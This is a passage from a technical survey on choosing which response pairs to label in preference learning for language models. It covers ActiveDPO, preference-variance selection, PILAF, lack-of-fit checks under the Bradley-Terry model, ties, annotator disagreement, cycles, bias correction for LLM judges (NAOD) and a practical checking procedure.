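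Lin and colleagues report the gains only as curves. They note that selection methods give similar results on noisy datasets and with larger models, and on Llama-2, their largest model, ActiveDPO finished one test about level with the other methods. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final responses, so the trial does not show whether people would prefer those responses. The comparison with APO is also uneven, because the APO runs did not generate new responses after each round.

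### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues generate several responses to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the win probability $p$ of every pair, and keep the prompts for which $p$ varies most. Since each pair counts in both orders, the mean of $p$ is 1/2, and the preference variance is

$$\mathbb E\big[(p-\tfrac12)^2\big] = \tfrac14 - \mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

Selecting for high preference variance thus means selecting for low outcome variance, which seems to contradict optimal design. Both criteria give low priority to prompts whose responses are nearly identical, because their pairs have low preference variance and feature differences close to zero. The criteria disagree on prompts with large reward differences, where the preference variance approaches its maximum of 1/4 while the information in a label approaches zero.

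Guo, Li and colleagues justify their rule with a theorem that bounds the norm of the DPO gradient by a multiple of the cube root of the preference variance under the current policy. At the start of training this variance is zero for every prompt, yet annotators' labels still produce a gradient, so the bound can hold only for labels that follow the policy's own predictions. Even for those labels, it implies only that prompts with low variance have small gradients, and prompts with high variance may have small gradients too.

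The experiments are more favourable than the theory. Models trained on high-variance prompts did better than those trained on random or low-variance prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of response quality. The rule also beat selection by reward gap when the reward model had only one or three billion parameters. With the original annotations of the UltraFeedback dataset, training on the top 10% of prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset. The rule requires a usable reward model, so it suits later rounds of labelling better than the first.

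### Changing how responses are generated

PILAF (Feng et al., 2025) changes the distribution from which the model generates responses in each round, rather than choosing among existing responses. It does this so that the gradient of the preference loss points in the same direction as the gradient of $J$. Han et al. consider PILAF the closest earlier work to their own.

For a log-linear policy, the gradient of the DPO loss is, to first order, an average over the labelled pairs of $p(1-p)$ times the error in the reward difference times $x$. This average is proportional to the gradient of $J$ if the current policy draws both responses independently and the outcome variance $p(1-p)$ is the same for all pairs. If the variances differ, pairs with $p$ near 0 or 1 contribute too little, and the developer would have to sample them more often, in proportion to $1/(p(1-p))$.

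Sampling to correct the average direction of the policy update gives lopsided pairs more labels, whereas an optimal design usually gives them fewer because it aims to reduce noise in the estimate. When the policy class can represent the true rewards and training converges, both methods lead to the same policy as the number of labels grows. The direction of the update matters when training stops early or when no policy in the class fits the annotators' preferences.

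## Checking a design when labels depart from the Bradley-Terry model

The efficiencies calculated so far assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they do not, an optimal design can lose its advantage over uniform random pairing. It can also make the misfit harder to detect, because it leaves out many of the pairs on which the model would fail.

### A reward that is not linear in the features

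Suppose that length is the only feature, and that responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words have true rewards of 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Annotators therefore prefer longer responses only up to 300 words. A developer assumes that each extra 100 words adds the same amount to the reward and guesses that this amount is 0.5. The locally optimal design then puts every label on the 100-word and 400-word responses, because they differ most in length. Their rewards differ by 1.5 over 300 words, so the developer estimates about 0.5 per 100 words. This appears to confirm the guess, and the fitted model accurately predicts how often annotators prefer each of the two responses.

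Comparing the 100-word and 200-word responses would instead have given a weight of 1.5, and comparing the 300-word and 400-word responses would have given −0.5. Uniform pairing also gives a wrong weight, 0.44, but its labels make the error detectable. The fitted model predicts that the 400-word response beats the 300-word one 61% of the time, while annotators choose it only 38% of the time.

The same thing happens with more features. If a design uses only $d$ pairs with linearly independent feature differences, the $d$ weights can reproduce every observed win rate exactly, leaving no discrepancy to test. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests*, describe this weakness in polynomial regression, where the classical optimal designs place observations at only as many points as there are coefficients. They prove that, if all departures count equally,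 a design has at least a fraction $r$ of the best possible lack-of-fit efficiency if and only if it spreads a fraction $r$ of its observations uniformly. The remaining observations can go wherever they are most informative.

The proof covers linear regression, so applying it to preference pairs is an inference. However, the loss of efficiency from including uniform pairing is easy to bound. If uniform pairing alone has a D-efficiency of $e$, Minkowski's determinant inequality implies that mixing a share $r$ of it into the D-optimal design gives a D-efficiency of at least $1 - r(1-e)$. For example, if $e = 0.5$, reserving 20% of the labels for uniform pairing leaves an efficiency of at least 0.9.

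*Robust Optimal Designs when Missing Data Happen at Random* (2020) also finds, for multiple linear regression, that design points should be more scattered when the form of the model is less certain. An error in the link function, which turns reward differences into probabilities, may matter less. In *Using particle swarm optimization to search for locally D-optimal designs* (2016), most designs computed for the logistic function stayed fairly efficient under three other link functions.

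*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the preferences, the best-fitting one depends on how the developer sampled the pairs. A developer can estimate the reward that uniform sampling would have given by weighting each label by its pair's share under uniform sampling divided by its share under the design. If the design reserves 20% of the labels for uniformly sampled pairs, no weight exceeds 5. Weighting raises the variance, so it is mainly useful as a check. If the weighted and unweighted estimates differ by much more than sampling error allows, the model probably lacks a feature, such as the square of length in this example.

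### The sandwich covariance

Let $q_k$ be the actual probability that the first response wins pair $k$. As the number of labels grows, the fitted weights approach the value $\theta^\dagger$ that satisfies

$$\sum_k w_k\,(q_k - p_k)\,x_k = 0,$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability at $\theta^\dagger$. Near this value, the estimation error is approximately $H^{-1}$ times the average of $(y-p)x$ over the labels. Taking the covariance gives the sandwich formula:

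$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n H^{-1} J H^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^\top, \qquad J = \sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)\,x_kx_k^\top .$$

This form of $J$ assumes independent labels and fixed numbers of labels per pair. The information matrix $H$ measures the curvature of the log-likelihood, and $J$ measures the actual noise in its gradient. If the model is correct, $J = H$ and the formula reduces to $H^{-1}/n$. Otherwise $H^{-1}/n$ uses the wrong noise level and can overstate or understate the precision.

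Suppose three items have rewards 4, 2 and 0, and annotators choose at random for 10% of labels. With 300 labels under uniform pairing, the standard error of the estimated difference between the top and bottom items is 0.29 from the inverse information matrix and 0.31 from the sandwich formula. The bias is much larger, since the estimate approaches 3.05 instead of 4 as the number of labels grows. The sandwich formula corrects the standard error around $\theta^\dagger$, but neither it nor more labels move $\theta^\dagger$ closer to the true rewards.

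### Careless labels, ties and hidden differences

Careless labels distort lopsided pairs most and leave even pairs unchanged. If 10% of labels are coin tosses, a 99-to-1 pair looks like a 94-to-6 pair, and its apparent reward difference falls from 4.6 to 2.8. In the three-item example, a design that compares only neighbours gives an estimate of 3.36 for the full range, while comparing the top and bottom items directly gives 2.65. The developer can add the share of careless labels to the model as a parameter, but estimating it requires some pairs with an obvious winner, which an optimal design tends to leave out.

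Random label errors distort predicted probabilities more than they distort rankings. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, then tests reward models on randomly flipped labels. Up to a point, the flips left accuracy unchanged, but they moved predicted probabilities towards 0.5. A design that relies on those predictions would overestimate the information in lopsided pairs.

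Errors are more common on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but it is harder to establish whether they follow the predicted curve. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The pooled choices followed a logistic curve, with about 76% correct at the smallest nonzero gap and 97% at the largest. The average response time was 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The choices support the shape of the model for a perceptual task, but the result may not carry over to judging two long answers.

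Ties reduce the value of close pairs. In the Chatbot Arena data that Xing uses, where people vote between the answers of two language models, 31% of votes are ties. If the developer discards ties, the information per comparison is $(1-t)\,p(1-p)$, where $t$ is the probability of a tie. Suppose 40% of comparisons on even pairs end in a tie, against 10% on 88-to-12 pairs. An even pair then gives 1.6 times as much information per comparison as an 88-to-12 pair, down from 2.4 times without ties. Counting ties as half a win keeps the votes but shrinks the estimated reward differences. A better choice is a model with a separate probability for ties, such as the one Rao and Kupper published in 1967.

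Tie rates also depend on the annotator. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found rates from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A tie may therefore mean that the annotator missed a real difference.

Xing models such hidden differences by multiplying the reward difference $\Delta$ by an attention factor $\beta$. An important factual error with $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives a win probability of 0.55, so the pair looks close. Its outcome variance is near the maximum, but a label provides information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about $\Delta$, about a hundredth of the value used in the design. Repeated comparisons under the same conditions can be used to estimate only the product $\beta\Delta$. To separate the two factors, the developer has to change the conditions, for example by giving annotators more time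 or a fact-checking tool. Response times may help identify the pairs that need this.

### Annotators who disagree

In the tilted-bar experiment, the slopes of the participants' individual curves differed by a factor of six, although everyone judged the same gaps. At the smallest gap, the fitted curves put the least sensitive participant at about 61% correct and the most sensitive at 94%. A model with a reliability parameter for each annotator, like that of Liu and colleagues, can account for such differences, but it still assumes that all annotators share the same underlying rewards.

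*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the common interpretation of $p$ as a preference rate in the whole population, with each label a random draw from that population. Suppose half of the annotators give brevity a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. When two responses differ by 1 in brevity, each is then preferred half the time on average, so the fitted weight is zero and the predictions are perfectly calibrated, even though no annotator is indifferent to brevity.

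The labels are not independent in this case, because each annotator contributes several labels that reflect the same taste. Replace $J$ with

$$J = \frac1n\sum_a s_a s_a^\top,$$

where $s_a$ is the sum of $(y-p)x$ over the labels from annotator $a$. With 100 randomly chosen annotators who each label ten such pairs, the inverse information matrix gives the brevity weight a standard error of 0.06, while the correct value is 0.16. Hiring more annotators with fewer labels each reduces the problem. If the two groups matter, the developer needs separate rewards for them, because a single reward can only describe their average.

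### Preferences that form cycles

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds along any closed loop of comparisons sum to zero, so the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Xing gives a case where this fails, even though A is the best item, B is second, and a majority chooses the better item in every pair. At one scale of this example, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55%, and B beats C 73%. When each pair gets an equal share of the labels, the fitted model ranks B above A.

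The fitted ranking depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model ranks A first. If they compare each of A and B only with C, it ranks B first. The model fits the labels perfectly in both cases because labels cannot contradict each other when the comparison graph has no loops. The path designs that are optimal for widely spaced rewards therefore cannot detect intransitive preferences.

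To test for cycles, the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model, simulates new labels from it many times, and checks whether the real data contain more cyclic variation than the simulations. Xing applied this test to Chatbot Arena, excluding ties and keeping 32 language models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations ($p = 0.008$). When ties counted as half wins, the evidence was weaker ($p = 0.06$). The votes come from different prompts and voters, and pooling them can create cycles even if each voter is consistent on each prompt.

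The cycles cause little error here. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss is sampling noise. A developer can accept an error this small once the design has enough loops to measure it. If the cycles cause a large error, the developer can instead use a general preference model, which predicts the outcome of each pair without giving every response a score but generally needs labels on more pairs.

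### Language-model judges with systematic bias

A judge's errors may cancel on random pairs but not on the pairs a design selects. Let $\delta$ be the judge's win probability minus the human win probability. If a developer treats the judge's labels as human labels, the fitted reward will differ from the one human labels would give, unless $\delta x$ averages to zero over the selected pairs.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* includes the bias in the statistical model. Human labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with weights $\theta$, while the judge chooses the first response with probability

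$$\sigma(\theta^\top x + a^\top b).$$

Here $b$ is a vector of features that predict the judge's bias, and $a$ holds their unknown weights. Let $A$ be the information about $\theta$ from the human and judge labels together, $D$ the information about $a$, and $C$ the block of the information matrix that links the two. The information about $\theta$ that remains after estimating the bias is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top .$$

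The subtracted term is the part of the apparent reward information that the bias could also explain. If $b = x$, the judge's labels identify only $\theta + a$, so they add no information about human preferences.

The method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), minimises $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(G\,I_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$. The matrix $G$ measures how much each error in the reward weights degrades the trained policy, as in the criterion of Han and colleagues. NAOD finds continuous weights on the pairs with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, rounds them to a set of distinct pairs, and then swaps pairs as long as this improves the criterion.

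The paper illustrates the effect of the correction with a small example that has one reward weight, $\theta$, and one bias weight, $a$. The first kind of pair has $x = 4$ and $b = 2$, and the second has $x = 2$ and $b = -4$. A design that ignores the bias puts every judge label on the first kind because its $x$ is larger. But these labels determine only $4\theta + 2a$, so they add no information about $\theta$. NAOD puts two thirds of the labels on the first kind and one third on the second. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, the design that ignores the bias has 2.1 times the policy loss of NAOD.

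#### The guarantee and the cost of learning the bias

With $n$ judge labels, the worst-case policy loss over small changes in the true parameters is, to leading order, at least the criterion value divided by $n$ for any estimator. The paper constructs an estimator that attains this bound if the number of human labels grows in proportion to $n$. The theorem assumes that the bias features are fixed in advance and describe the bias correctly.

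In practice, the developer has to learn these features from earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and the judge. Using $m$ such comparisons adds a term proportional to $1/m$ to the policy loss, and this term can be larger for NAOD than for the design that ignores the bias. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than that design with 240 or 480 earlier comparisons, about the same with 960, and better with 1,920.

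Another simulation fixed the bias features at their correct values. The policy loss, multiplied by $n$, was about 0.43 for NAOD, 0.53 for random selection and 1.14 for the design that ignored the bias. All three fitted the labels with the same model, which included the bias, so the third design did worse than random selection because it chose comparisons by optimising the wrong information matrix.

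A third simulation left the bias out of the fitted model. The scaled loss predicted from the information matrix was 0.39, but the actual loss was 27.6. When the model included the correct bias feature, the predicted loss was 0.69 and the actual loss was 0.70. A developer who compared only the predicted losses would have chosen the model without the bias feature, even though its actual loss was 39 times as large.

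#### The test on Chatbot Arena

The main experiment uses 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons and 17 language-model judges. It combines 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels and averages results over 15 budgets and 15 random splits. Regret is the policy value lost relative to a reward fitted to separate human labels. Accuracy is the share of held-out human choices predicted correctly, with half credit for ties.

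| Selection rule for judge labels | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret is 29% lower than that of the policy-weighted design without the correction and 19% lower than D-optimal selection's. Its advantage over D-optimal selection shrinks with more judge labels. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human ones, D-optimal selection had slightly lower regret, though the difference was within the margin of error. D-optimal selection halves the regret of random selection, but none of the designs is clearly more accurate than random selection.

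Every method learned its features from 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, which the budgets do not count. This dataset is almost 17 times the largest budget of human labels. The reward model also has only two features per judge. The result suggests that NAOD uses judge labels well when a developer already has a large human dataset, but it does not show that the method reduces the total number of human labels needed.

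### Reusing selected labels for another model

Developers often replace their models and may want to keep the old labels, but pairs that were informative for one model's features can be much less informative for another's. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tests this by selecting data with one model, training a second model on that data, and comparing its learning curve with the curve from random sampling. According to *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), the 2018 study found such transfer unreliable on standard language-processing tasks, and the second model can do worse than it would with randomly selected data.

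Transfer can also succeed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a small reward model to select solutions to mathematics problems for training larger reward models. This selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling, based on the slopes of the fitted curves. However, a large reward model supplied the labels, and the task was to judge single solutions. None of these three studies tests human preference pairs.

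Before reusing labels, a developer can compute the information matrix of the labeled comparisons with the new model's features and compare it with the matrix for a random sample of the same size. This requires no new labels and shows which feature directions the old design missed, but not whether the new model's features are adequate.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines these checks. The last column separates published support from inference.

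| Step | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve about 20% of labels for uniform random pairing | Errors on pairs the design leaves out | Bischoff and Miller for linear regression; the extension to pairs and the 20% are inference |
| 2. Test calibration on the reserve | Missing features, careless labels | Inference |
| 3. Compute the efficiency of the labels actually collected | Losses from ties, rounding and wrong guesses about rewards | The equivalence theorem and the sandwich formula |
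| 4. Repeat some pairs | Disagreement and inconsistency | Inference |
| 5. Compare learning curves with random pairing | Whether the calculated gain is real | The protocol of *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* |
| 6. Stop designing when the gain falls below its cost | Whether further selection is worthwhile | Inference |

With a budget of 5,000 labels, the reserve contains 1,000. The developer fits the model to the designed labels, sorts the reserve into ten groups by predicted probability, and compares each group's predicted and observed win rates. Each observed rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the test detects only fairly large errors. Overfitting also makes predictions too extreme, so the developer should run the same test on designed labels left out of the fit. If the model is calibrated on these labels but not on the reserve, overfitting is probably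 not the cause. After the test, the reserve can join the training data.

In the third step, the developer recomputes the outcome variances from the final fit, divides the determinant of the information matrix for the collected labels by the determinant for uniform pairing, and takes the $d$th root. A value of 1.3 means that 1,000 designed labels should be as informative as 1,300 random ones. Repeating the calculation with $HJ^{-1}H$, the inverse of the sandwich, in place of the information matrix shows whether the gain holds under the actual noise.

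Repeated pairs should include some labels from the same annotator and some from different ones. In the brevity example, two labels from one annotator agree 79% of the time, but two from different annotators agree only 50%. The calibration test would not detect this disagreement. If the same annotator often gives different answers to the same pair, the cause is more likely to be a close pair, a hidden difference or carelessness.

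The reserve also provides a learning curve for random pairing, up to 1,000 labels, without further labelling. Several seeds are necessary because differences in accuracy between designs are often small. If the design improves accuracy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.9 points with five seeds and ±0.8 with fifteen. When every seed uses the same labels, the spread in results reflects only the variation from training, so the developer should also resample the labels.

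The learning curves then show how many random labels would match the next designed batch. If it takes 1,100 random labels to match 1,000 designed ones and each label costs \$3, the design saves \$300. Once computing, retraining and waiting for each batch cost more than the design saves, the developer should switch to uniform random pairing for the remaining labels.
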